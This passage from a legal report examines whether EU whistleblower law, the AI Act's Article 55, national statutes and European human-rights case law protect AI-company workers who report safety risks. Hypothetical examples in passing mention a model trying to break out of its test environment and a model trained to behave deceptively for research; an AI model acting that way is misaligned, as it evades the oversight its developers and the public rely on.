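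The Directive protects people who report anonymously if they are later identified and suffer retaliation, provided they meet its other conditions. It lets member states decide whether organisations and authorities must accept anonymous reports. According to NEIWA, national practices range from total prohibition to full acceptance.

An anonymous reporter may later have to prove that they made the report, so it helps to keep a copy and the login details for any secure inbox. Anonymity also offers limited practical safety in a small team, where managers may guess who reported a test result that only four people saw. If they guess wrong and punish a colleague, that colleague has a good argument for protection as a third person connected with the whistleblower.

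## Is failing to reduce systemic risk a reportable breach?

A failure to reduce systemic risk can be a reportable breach, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate that risk. A provider that does nothing breaches Article 55. It is harder to judge whether a provider is in breach when it has tested its model and added safeguards that a worker considers inadequate, because the Act sets no limit on how much risk may remain.

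### What counts as a breach

The Directive's definition of a breach includes omissions, which matters because most failures under Article 55 are things a company did not do. According to the recitals, conduct can be a breach whether national law treats it as criminal, administrative or something else.

Under the Directive, conduct that breaks no rule on its face is still a breach if it defeats the object or purpose of the rules. This clause probably doesn't make every dangerous model a breach, even though Article 1 of the AI Act names a high level of protection of health and safety among its aims. Article 1 also names support for innovation, and recital 42 of the Directive explains that the clause is about "abusive practices" as the EU's Court of Justice defines them. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a company had claimed EU export refunds for starch products that it sent to Switzerland and then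 shipped straight back. The Court described two elements of abuse: the company observes the letter of the rules without achieving their purpose, and it artificially creates the required conditions to gain an advantage.

An AI provider would come close to abuse if its staff found the prompts that reveal a dangerous capability and removed them from the test before recording the result. The provider would then have an evaluation on file, but one designed to miss the risk. An honest disagreement between managers and an engineer about whether a model is safe enough is not abuse.

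A potential breach must be "very likely to occur", and this test applies to the breach rather than the harm it might cause. Suppose a researcher estimates a 2% chance that a model will help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. That estimate does not show that a breach is likely. An email in which a manager cancels the remaining safety tests so that the model can launch on Monday does show that a breach is likely, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

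### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that place it in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a hundredth of that figure as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model crossed it. Releasing the model as open source does not remove these duties.

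Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A missed notification is one of the easiest breaches to report, because nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is.

Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended AI Act sets out four duties in Article 55. The table pairs each with hypothetical failures.

| Duty | Clearer breach | Harder to judge |
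| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing | The company did no adversarial testing | The company used a test that some experts consider outdated |
| Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use | Nobody assessed whether the model could assist cyberattacks | The safeguards stop most misuse but not all |
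| Track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | Managers hid a death that the company had traced to its chatbot | The model's part in the harm is doubtful |
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Former staff can still download the model | The defences would stop criminals but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service |

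The incident duty covers only serious incidents. The AI Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model that tries to break out of its test environment and fails has not caused a serious incident. The provider may still have to act on the result, because it is evidence about risks that the provider must assess and mitigate.

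### How much mitigation is enough?

Article 55 relies on terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art". It does not set an acceptable probability of disaster or the number of attacks a safeguard must withstand. Lawmakers had good reason to avoid fixed tests for a technology that changes every few months, but without them two competent engineers can look at the same safeguards and disagree about whether the company is breaking the law.

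Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risk, which means reducing it but not eliminating it entirely. A token measure cannot be enough, because the duty would then have no effect. Proportionality is the best guide to how much mitigation is enough. Under Article 56, the measures in codes of practice should be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. A filter that would be adequate against spam may therefore be inadequate against instructions for making a pathogen. Proportionality is a more useful guide when the danger is well understood than when people disagree about how probable the harm is.

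A report about what the company did is therefore usually stronger than a report about how safe the model is. Experts can disagree about whether safeguards are too weak. An outsider can more easily judge a report that the safeguards failed in 30% of the company's own tests and that managers described them as robust in the risk assessment.

### The legal status of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission describes as a "voluntary, practical tool", explains in more detail how providers can fulfil their obligations. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that complies with one will be presumed to meet the duties it covers. The AI Act attaches no such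 presumption to the Code, so following it is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to the news site PPC Land. Article 55 still binds Meta as much as any signatory.

Departing from the Code is therefore not automatically an infringement. A worker who reports only that her company signed the Code and ignored one of its measures has not yet identified a breach of EU law. She should connect the measure to an Article 55 duty and, if she can, explain that the company did nothing equivalent. According to the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), signatories undertake to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are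 acceptable. If a company released a model before anyone had determined this, and had no other process for doing so, she has good evidence that the company did not properly assess the risk. The Code is weaker evidence against a company that never signed it, though it still helps to show what counts as good practice.

The Code itself needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to a single commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment's first measure requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets this requirement by analysing the text, its context and its purpose, along with general principles such as proportionality. A court should not expect an engineer to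 carry out that kind of analysis before reporting a concern.

Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories to the Code that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, although Article 55 already applied to them. The Code also includes promises to workers who raise concerns, but these are separate from its use as evidence of a breach.

### Models used only inside the company

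AI companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones (cited in Pistillo). A company could also keep a model for its own use permanently. Whether Article 55 applies to such a model is an open question.

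The argument against starts from the wording of the AI Act. The act covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, and putting into service includes supply "for own use". For general-purpose AI models, the act mentions only placing on the market, which means the first supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. In ordinary language, a company that runs a model on its own servers for its own staff has not placed it on any market. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

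The best argument that the AI Act covers internal models comes from the same recital. When a provider builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this argument persuasive because a company gets little use out of a model until engineers connect it to tools, data and computing power, which makes it part of a system, such as an internal coding agent. Pistillo adds that excluding internal models would have an odd result, because the Act could apply to a company's internal use of a narrow, less capable model but not to its internal use of the most powerful models.

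Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This suggests that lawmakers did not intend the exemption for internal processes to cover these models. A provider can reply that the relevant obligations are only those for models on the market, and that a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

A broader theory is that "placing on the market" includes any supply for use in the provider's own business. Pistillo concedes that this would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A court is unlikely to conclude that lawmakers used two terms for almost the same thing.

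The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a middle position. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) summarises them, a model that stays inside the company still counts as on the market if something the provider offers to outsiders depends on it, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens applicants for jobs in Dublin would meet this test, and one that reviews every update to a public chatbot before release arguably would too. A model that only helps researchers explore ideas for future models is harder to include, though many people worry most about that use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

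Providers can also invoke two exceptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and uses only for "scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, using a distinction from EU chemicals law between controlled laboratory work and research aimed at products. On this reading, the exemption covers a small model trained to behave deceptively so that researchers can study it, but not a model that speeds up the training of the company's next product. Pistillo accepts that the comparison with chemicals is imperfect, since pure science can be enormous in scale and can end up in products. Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when internal use begins, even if the public does not yet have access.

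The dispute matters less if the company plans to release the model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to guidelines quoted by PPC Land. It expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks and protect the model throughout that lifecycle. Freshfields notes that the duty to notify may arise before training is complete. A provider could cite Article 2(8) against a report made during development, but that defence is much weaker after release because Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development.

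The argument for coverage is fairly strong for a model that staff in the EU use every day through an internal system, and stronger still if the company's products depend on it. The argument is weak for a model that only a research team outside the EU can use.

### The reasonable-grounds test

A whistleblower can be protected without resolving these disputes correctly. Article 6(1)(a) of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. A reasonable mistake of fact or law therefore does not remove protection. For example, an engineer could make a mistake of fact by misreading a log and reporting that nobody ran a test, or a mistake of law by accurately reporting that nobody assessed an internal model but wrongly believing that Article 55 applies to it.

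A worker needs more than a sincere belief to have reasonable grounds. Under recital 32, the test depends on the circumstances and the information available to the person at the time, and recital 43 excludes unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay. A court may well expect the head of an evaluation team to be more careful about test results than a recruiter, and may expect less legal precision from either than from the company's lawyers. When specialists disagree about a legal question and no court has settled it, a worker who relies on one of the serious answers should normally have reasonable grounds.

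It helps to keep a record of those grounds. Koivula and Koch advise whistleblowers to focus on facts and specify which rules they believe the company is violating. They also describe Third Opinion, a service in which the AI Whistleblower Initiative puts a worker's anonymous questions to independent experts without asking for confidential information. If the experts explain why the conduct is concerning, their answer would support the worker's claim to have had reasonable grounds.

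The test protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach, which is different from reasonably believing there is a danger. Suppose an engineer writes to a friend that her company "follows every rule, but the rules are far too weak". The employer could later use that message to argue that she never believed she was reporting a breach.

### Skipped evaluations on a released model

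If an evaluator learns that her company did no adversarial testing before releasing a model with systemic risk, her claim to protection is very strong. Article 55 requires the provider to conduct and document this testing, so she can report its absence without showing that the model is dangerous. The AI Office can check her report by requesting the records.

The company might answer that it had tested an earlier version. That defence is reasonable if the final changes were small, since the Commission treats a provider's further development as part of the same model's lifecycle, but poor if later training added major capabilities that nobody tested. If the company skipped only one of twelve planned tests, the evaluator has a weaker argument that it broke the law, and the argument depends on whether the other eleven covered the same risk. She could still have reasonable grounds, particularly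 if colleagues had warned that the missing test was the only one for a serious danger.

A whistleblower might also be wrong about whether the model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because companies often keep training figures secret. Her belief is easy to defend if the company describes the model as having systemic risk, or if the model outperforms the company's earlier systemic-risk models.

### Weak security for model weights

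A security engineer finds that several hundred contractors can copy the weights of a released model with systemic risk, and that the company keeps no record of who does. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the provider's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards.

His claim is strong, and Koivula and Koch consider this kind of report safe. He does not have to wait for a theft or show that one is very likely, because failing to provide adequate protection is already a breach.

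It is hard to say what counts as "adequate". Open access without records falls below any sensible standard, and an internal audit that managers ignored would strengthen his case. His case would be weaker if the company had strict access controls and he believed only that a determined foreign intelligence service could defeat them, because many well-run companies could not withstand such an attack. But adequacy also depends on what a thief could do with the model, so even then his report could be reasonable if the company's own tests had found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

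### Dangerous capabilities in an internal-only model

A researcher in a developer's Paris office discovers that a model the company uses only internally can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Nobody has assessed the risk. Her claim is uncertain because a dangerous capability is not itself a breach. She has to argue that Article 55 applies to the model and that the company has failed to assess or mitigate the risk.

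The second part is straightforward. For the first, she can point out that staff in Paris use the model in an internal coding agent, so it counts as placed on the market under recital 97. The Commission's guidelines support her if the company's public products depend on the agent. Koivula and Koch's doubts about internal deployment should make her cautious, but they also make it harder for her employer to call her reading of the law unreasonable.

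Her claim becomes much stronger if the company has scheduled a release for next month and cancelled the risk assessment, because she would then be reporting a breach that is very likely to occur. It is also stronger if she learns that the company never notified the Commission of a model it plans to release. It is weakest if a small team outside the EU is studying the model in isolation and the company has no plans to use or sell it.

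### A lawful risk that the worker considers unacceptable

In the lawful-risk case, a safety researcher works for a company that has signed the Code. The company tested its new model, found that the model could give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and added safeguards. In further tests, the safeguards failed in one of every fifty attempts. Under the company's safety framework, which sets out its own rules for managing systemic risk, this result is acceptable. Managers recorded the decision and released the model. The researcher thinks the failure rate is far too high.

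Her claim under the Directive is weak, even if she is right that a disaster is likely. The company carried out each step that Article 55 requires, and no EU rule sets a maximum failure rate. The object-or-purpose clause is unlikely to help her, because the company did not create a false appearance of compliance.

Her best argument is that Article 55 requires effective mitigation. If the possible harm is grave enough, perhaps a safeguard that fails in one attempt in fifty does not meaningfully mitigate the risk, since an attacker can keep trying. The vagueness of the duty would then help her, because a qualified expert could reasonably believe that the company had fallen short of it. A court might accept this if she can point to something beyond her own judgement, such as a practical safeguard that comparable companies use and hers rejected to save money. It is less likely to accept that every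 serious disagreement about acceptable risk gives a worker reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred. That would protect almost any report about AI safety, whereas the Directive is limited to reports of breaches.

The researcher should also check whether the company has breached Article 55 despite complying with its safety framework, which is the company's own document. If managers raised the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results, or if the framework ignores a type of attack that the company's testers had already demonstrated, she may have a breach to report. Either fact would support a claim that the company failed to assess the risk properly, whatever the right failure rate is. If she finds nothing like this and believes only that the law should demand more, the Directive probably does not protect her.

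## Which national laws protect reports of risks that break no EU rule?

A worker who reports a serious but lawful risk has a weak claim to protection under the Directive but may have a good one under national law. The whistleblower statutes of Ireland, France, the Netherlands and Sweden cover some dangers or harms as well as breaches of law. The German, Spanish and Italian statutes generally require a breach.

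The Directive allows these differences. Article 2(2) preserves member states' power to extend protection to "areas or acts" outside the Directive's scope, and Article 25(1) lets them introduce or keep rules more favourable to reporting persons. Article 25(2) stops a state from using the Directive as grounds for reducing existing protection, but only in areas the Directive covers. A parliament that has chosen to protect reports of lawful risks can therefore probably withdraw that protection.

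### Three kinds of national law

Some national laws stay close to the EU minimum. Austria's, for example, covers the Directive's areas and a set of corruption offences. Other laws also cover breaches of purely national rules, such as any crime. The broadest laws extend to harm or danger to the public interest, even if nobody has broken a rule.

The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) found that a large majority of member states had extended the scope of their laws beyond the directive's minimum. About half had added further areas of national law, such as corruption or other serious offences. Several covered all serious breaches of national law that may harm the public interest, but this does not help someone whose employer has broken no law.

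The Commission also found some national laws too narrow. Several did not cover conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, and several left out elements such as reasonable suspicions or breaches that are very likely to occur. In those countries, even a worker with a plausible argument under Article 55 of the AI Act may have less protection under national law than the Directive requires.

Rankings of national whistleblower laws are a poor guide to whether those laws protect reports of lawful risks. *Raising the Floor*, a 2026 study of all 27 member states by the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit, gives Germany and Ireland full marks for breadth of subject matter, although their laws treat lawful risks in opposite ways. The score measures how well each law covers the fields in which the EU has authority.

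The differences are easiest to see with the safety researcher whose company lawfully released a model although its safeguards against biological-weapons misuse failed in one in fifty attempts. Suppose she reports her concern internally and attaches the test results.

### Ireland: danger to health or safety

Ireland gives the researcher the clearest protection. The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), the revised text of the Irish statute, lists the "relevant wrongdoings" that a worker may disclose. One is that anyone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be "endangered". The Act lists crimes, failures to comply with a legal obligation and breaches of EU law separately, so the danger does not have to be unlawful.

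She doesn't have to prove the danger either. Information qualifies if she reasonably believes it "tends to show" a relevant wrongdoing, and the court presumes that a disclosure is protected until someone proves otherwise. The word "endangered" also helps her. The Directive's standard is whether a breach is very likely, but people can be in danger even when harm is unlikely, as when they share a road with a drunk driver. Her employer would answer that a remote possibility endangers nobody. The test results are a good reply to that, but a general belief that frontier AI is dangerous would not be.

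One exception could deny protection to AI evaluators. A matter is not a relevant wrongdoing if detecting or investigating it is the function of the worker or her employer, unless it involves an act or omission by the employer. The researcher is still protected because her own employer released the model. An evaluator at an outside testing firm in Dublin is less clearly protected, because finding dangerous capabilities is the firm's business and its client made the decision to release. If the firm dismissed the evaluator to keep the client, it could argue that her disclosure was never protected. She could reply that the Directive allows no such exception, but only if she was reporting a breach that the Directive covers.

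The Irish test applies regardless of where the wrongdoing occurs or which country's law governs it. An engineer in Dublin can therefore report a danger that managers created in San Francisco, or a breach of Californian law.

### France: threat or harm to the general interest

The *LOI no 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022) rewrote the French definition of a whistleblower. The definition includes a person who reports "une menace ou un préjudice pour l'intérêt général", a threat or harm to the general interest. *Les lanceurs d'alerte* (2023), a legal note from Ucanss, the employers' federation of the French social security system, lists threats and harms alongside crimes and breaches of international commitments, EU law, statutes and regulations. A threat can therefore qualify even if it is not a crime or a breach of any of these rules.

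In France, the reported threat or harm no longer has to be serious. The 2016 definition, quoted in a paper from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, required threats or harm to be "graves" (serious), but the 2022 law dropped that word. The threat from a model that gives novices useful help with a biological weapon would arguably have met the old test anyway.

The wording of the French definition favours the researcher, because it covers "threat or harm" to the general interest separately from breaches. Her employer's best reply is that lawmakers have already decided, through the AI Act, how much AI risk the general interest allows, so a company that complies with the Act does not threaten that interest. But this reading would make the words "threat or harm" nearly redundant. A French court might still hesitate to treat a documented disagreement between experts as a threat,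 and the researcher must also have acted in good faith and without direct financial consideration.

### The Netherlands: abuse affecting the public interest

Dutch law protects reports of a "misstand", or abuse. An abuse is either a breach of EU law or an act or omission that affects the public interest and involves a breach of certain rules or a danger. The dangers include those to public health or people's safety ("een gevaar voor de volksgezondheid, voor de veiligheid van personen"), wording that the Dutch dental association KNMT reproduces in its reporting rules. The definition dates from February 2023, and Transparency International Nederland's *Whistleblowing Frameworks 2026* (2026) still cited that version in July 2026.

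The Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2023), the Dutch whistleblowers' authority, explains that an abuse affecting the public interest usually shows a pattern or is a single serious or extensive act. Releasing one dangerous model could count as such an act.

The definition ends with the phrase "als gevolg van een onbehoorlijke wijze van handelen of nalaten" ("as a result of improper acts or omissions"). This phrase could apply to every danger in the list or only to the last one, danger to the proper functioning of a public service or company. If it applies to them all, the researcher has to show that her managers behaved improperly, which is hard when they followed the company's framework and recorded their decision.

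An earlier version of the text supports her. The 2016 version in the Staatsblad (2016), the Dutch official gazette, repeated "een gevaar" ("a danger") before each danger, so it is more natural to attach the phrase only to the last one. The Huis voor Klokkenluiders still explains it that way. Even on the stricter reading, conduct can be improper without being unlawful.

A worker might instead report that a company has departed from its own safety framework. Internal rules count under the Dutch definition only if the employer adopted them on the basis of a legal requirement. The worker could argue that the framework meets this condition because it is how the company carries out Article 55. The company would answer that the Code, which asks for the framework, is voluntary.

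### Sweden: misconduct of public interest

Sweden's whistleblower act, *Lag om skydd för personer som rapporterar om missförhållanden* (2021), as enacted, covers "missförhållanden som det finns ett allmänintresse av att de kommer fram" (misconduct that there is a public interest in bringing to light). A separate paragraph covers conduct that contravenes EU law within the Directive's scope or defeats its purpose. The public-interest paragraph contains no requirement that the misconduct be unlawful, which suggests that lawful conduct can qualify.

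Earlier Swedish law supports the same reading. Regeringen's *Ett särskilt skydd för arbetstagare som slår larm om allvarliga missförhållanden*, the government's proposal for the previous whistleblower act, covered offences punishable by imprisonment and comparable misconduct, so lawmakers were already using "missförhållanden" for more than crimes. The researcher's employer could still argue that a careful, documented and lawful decision is not misconduct, and the Act does not define the word.

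The Swedish Act protects reports to EU institutions only if they concern the breaches in the EU-law paragraph. If she reports to the AI Office, she therefore can't rely on the public-interest test and needs an EU breach. Her company's internal channel or the competent Swedish authority's channel is safer.

Workers in other countries should also check whether their national law covers reports to EU bodies before using the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Article 6(4) of the Directive protects people who report breaches within its scope to those bodies, but national protection for reporting risks that break no EU rule may not cover reports made to them.

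### Germany, Spain and Italy: a breach comes first

Germany's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* covers reports of breaches. It first lists "Verstöße, die strafbewehrt sind" (breaches that carry a criminal penalty), then breaches punishable by a regulatory fine if the broken rule protects life, limb or health, or the rights of workers or their representatives. A long list of breaches in particular areas of law follows, and it has included breaches of the AI Act since July 2026. A danger to health that breaks no rule is therefore outside the statute, however serious it is.

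Spain's Law 2/2023 covers reports of criminal offences, serious or very serious administrative offences, and breaches of EU law in the Directive's areas. This helps a worker who discovers fraud or a serious violation of Spanish safety rules. It helps the researcher only if she can connect the release to such an offence or to a breach of the AI Act.

The reference to the public interest in Italy's Legislative Decree 24/2023 narrows what people can report. A reportable violation must harm the public interest or the integrity of the organisation, and must also belong to one of the decree's listed types. For staff of private companies, those types are mainly breaches of EU law, because the decree's broader category of administrative, accounting, civil and criminal offences applies to the public sector.

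Italian law gives limited protection to workers whose company has adopted an organisational model under Legislative Decree 231/2001, a set of internal rules for preventing the crimes for which a company can be liable. Staff can report violations of the model internally, even if the conduct is not itself an offence. This would help the researcher only if her company had included the relevant safety rule in its model.

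No court appears to have applied any of these tests to an AI safety risk, so the outcomes in the table are predictions based on the wording of the statutes.

| State | Scope test | Is an unlawful act needed? | Likely outcome for the researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | Danger to the health or safety of any individual | No | Protected if her evidence supports a real danger |
| France | Threat or harm to the general interest | No | Probably protected |
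| Netherlands | Act or omission that affects the public interest and endangers public health or safety | No, but a strict reading requires improper conduct | Probably protected |
| Sweden | Misconduct that there is a public interest in bringing to light | Apparently not | Probably protected if she reports internally or to a Swedish authority, but not if she reports to the AI Office |
| Germany | Crimes, certain breaches punishable by fines, and breaches in listed areas, including the AI Act | Yes, or conduct that defeats a rule's purpose | Not protected unless she has reasonable grounds to believe that the company breached a covered rule |
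| Spain | Breaches of EU law in the Directive's areas, crimes, and serious administrative offences | Yes | Same as Germany |
| Italy (private companies) | Mainly breaches of EU law that harm the public interest or the company's integrity | Yes, except for violations of a 231 model | Same as Germany, unless the 231 model covers the safety rule |

### Same concern, different rights

Suppose two engineers at an AI developer, one in Dublin and one in Munich, see the same test results and send the same manager identical warnings about a release. The company dismisses both. The Dublin engineer can argue that the release endangered people's safety, and the court starts from the presumption that her disclosure was protected. The Munich engineer has to persuade a court that he had reasonable grounds to believe the company had breached the AI Act, which is harder still if his warning described the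 release as lawful.

The two engineers can't easily solve this by having the one in Dublin make the report. If the Munich engineer sends her his test logs and his employer finds out, German law will normally govern his claim. That law protects people who assist with a report only if the report falls within the German statute, and a report about a lawful risk does not. A transfer between offices could also change a worker's rights even if her job stays the same.

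A group-wide company policy that describes only the Irish rules would mislead staff in Munich, and one that describes only the German rules could discourage staff in Dublin from making reports that Irish law protects.

According to NEIWA's April 2026 submission to the Commission, people often cannot tell whether a concern falls within the Directive's scope, and this uncertainty can delay or prevent reports. The network added that national extensions have diverged, which undermines harmonisation and complicates cross-border cases. One member said that most of the irregularities reported to its external channel concerned other provisions of national law, which suggests that people report concerns without first checking whether the Directive covers them.

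Another comment in the submission could have been about the AI Act. It said it was unclear how Article 2 relates to later EU laws that rely on the Directive's reporting mechanism, and recommended revising the Directive's list of areas to take account of those laws.

The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* reached a similar view in 2026. The committee consulted 84 organisations, most of them during visits to five countries, and many considered the directive's scope too narrow. The committee warned that people may be unsure of their rights and stay silent when protection depends on which area of EU law is at issue. The consultation is good evidence of dissatisfaction, but it does not measure how many reports this uncertainty prevents. The stakeholders were also mainly concerned with social and workplace issues, such as labour rights, not dangerous technology.

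### Should the EU minimum be wider?

NEIWA recommends a broader minimum covering "serious wrongdoing", which would include breaches of national law and of more areas of EU law but exclude personal grievances. This would remove many arguments about which statute belongs on which list. It might not help the Munich engineer, though, because the engineer reports no breach, and NEIWA does not explain whether serious wrongdoing would include a lawful danger.

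The case for protecting reports of risks that break no EU rule is that dangers often appear before the laws that address them. Lawmakers could not list every hazardous capability of future AI models when they wrote the AI Act, and the people most likely to notice a new one work inside the companies. A worker who has to find a breach before she can safely speak may wait until the harm has happened, or spend her time on legal research she is poorly equipped to do.

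One objection is that the EU lacks the power to protect every report in the public interest. The Directive rests on the EU's powers in particular policy areas, and the Government Accountability Project, which favours broad protection, accepts that these limits keep it from being comprehensive. Invoking freedom of expression does not remove the limits because, as the EESC points out, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the EU no new powers.

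This objection is weaker for AI. The EU already regulates AI across its internal market, and the AI Act covers some lawful systems that are dangerous. Under Article 82, a national authority that finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health or safety must require the company to deal with the risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to mitigate a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Authorities can therefore act on some risks without finding a breach, but an insider who warns them about the same risks may have no protection under the Directive.

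A second objection is that a public-interest test is too vague, and Sweden's experience supports it. During consultation on the Act, the police, the financial supervisor, a trade union confederation and others called the word "allmänintresse" (public interest) unclear, according to a paper from the Riksdagen, Sweden's parliament. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen warned that people unsure of their protection might decide not to report. A broad test can therefore cause the same hesitation as a long list of statutes. It also exposes employers to disputes that are really disagreements about policy, and it could send authorities many reports they cannot act on.

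These criticisms apply less to the Irish wording. Danger to someone's health or safety is a narrower and more familiar concept than the public interest, and a court can test it against evidence. The Act took effect in July 2014 (Irish Statute Book, *Protected Disclosures Act 2014*, 2014), so the EU would be borrowing wording that has been in force for more than twelve years. An EU minimum standard based on it would leave out some serious AI concerns, such as large-scale manipulation of voters, but it would cover the biological-weapons case in both Munich and Dublin.

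## When does the European Convention on Human Rights protect a whistleblower?

An engineer in Munich who reports a danger that breaks no law has little protection under the German whistleblower statute. He can still invoke Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), which protects freedom of expression and can protect workers who disclose lawful conduct. A court weighs six criteria to decide such a case, so the outcome is harder to predict than that of a claim under the Irish statute.

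The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, not an EU law. All EU member states are parties to it, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated it. A worker can rely on the Convention whether or not the report concerns a breach of EU law, because the Convention does not depend on the Directive.

Article 10 of the Convention allows states to restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims. These include public safety, protecting other people's reputation or rights, and preventing the disclosure of confidential information (European Court of Human Rights factsheet, *Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information*, 2024). Whistleblower cases usually depend on whether the sanction was proportionate to the aim.

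The Convention binds states, and most AI developers are private companies. But a state must sometimes protect free expression against private parties. If a company dismisses a worker for speaking out, and the national courts uphold the dismissal without properly weighing her freedom of expression, the state may have violated Article 10.

### The *Guja* criteria

The European Court of Human Rights first set out its criteria for protecting whistleblowers in the case of Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. Guja lost his job after giving the press two documents showing that a senior politician had interfered in criminal proceedings. The judges unanimously found a violation of the Convention and awarded him €10,000 in damages, according to the court's press release, *Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

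In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights returned to the criteria. The judgment came from its Grand Chamber, the 17 judges who hear its most important cases.

| Criterion | *Guja* (2008) | What *Halet* (2023) added or confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available channels | Tell a superior or competent authority first, and the public only as a last resort | A worker may go outside directly if internal channels are unreliable, retaliation is likely, or the information concerns the core of the employer's business |
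| Public interest | Illegal conduct or wrongdoing | Lawful but reprehensible conduct and some matters of public debate can also qualify |
| Authenticity | Check carefully, as far as circumstances permit, that the information is accurate | A worker who checked diligently does not lose protection just because the information proves wrong |
| Detriment | Damage to the public authority | All harmful effects count, including harm to third parties and to public interests |
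| Good faith | A personal grievance or hope of gain weakens protection | A worker who relies on mere rumour does not act in good faith |
| Severity of the sanction | The penalty and its consequences | The combined effect of several penalties counts, as does their deterrent effect on others |

No criterion ranks above the others. The court examines each one and then weighs them together.

### *Heinisch*: a nurse's criminal complaint

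In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Brigitte Heinisch, who worked in a Berlin nursing home run by Vivantes, a company majority-owned by the city-state of Berlin. For almost two years, she and her colleagues told managers that there were too few staff to care for patients properly. Inspectors had also found serious shortcomings. In December 2004 her lawyer filed a criminal complaint accusing Vivantes of fraud for charging for care it did not provide. Prosecutors dropped the case, Vivantes dismissed her without notice, and a German appeal court held that her complaint had breached her duty of loyalty.

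The Strasbourg court found a violation. It accepted that employees owe loyalty to their employer, even under ordinary private-law contracts, but held that the public's interest in the care of vulnerable people outweighed the company's business interests. Heinisch could go to the prosecutors because further internal complaints were unlikely to achieve anything. The Council of Europe's *Nurse compensated after being fired for whistleblowing* reports that the German courts then reopened her case and Vivantes agreed to pay her €90,000.

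### *Gawlik*: a doctor who did not check

Lothar Gawlik, who brought the European Court of Human Rights case *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), had been deputy chief physician at Liechtenstein's only public hospital. He saw in the hospital's electronic files that patients had died after receiving morphine, and he concluded that his superior was practising euthanasia. He told the chair of a parliamentary committee and then the public prosecutor. Two outside experts later found that the treatment had been justified. Gawlik had known the electronic files were incomplete but had not checked the paper files, which would have shown him that his suspicion was unfounded.

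The hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice, and the Strasbourg court found no violation. It accepted that his motives were proper but held that he had made a very serious accusation without a check he could easily have carried out. According to *Offener Brief an die Grosse Kammer des EGMR Gawlik vs Liechtenstein* (2021), a page by the German group Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a panel of judges refused to send the case to the Grand Chamber, as happens with about 95% of requests.

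### *Halet*: lawful tax avoidance

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In late 2012 he gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters, which became part of the LuxLeaks revelations. The tax arrangements were legal. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg appeal court fined him €1,000 because it thought his documents added too little to the public debate to justify the harm to PwC.

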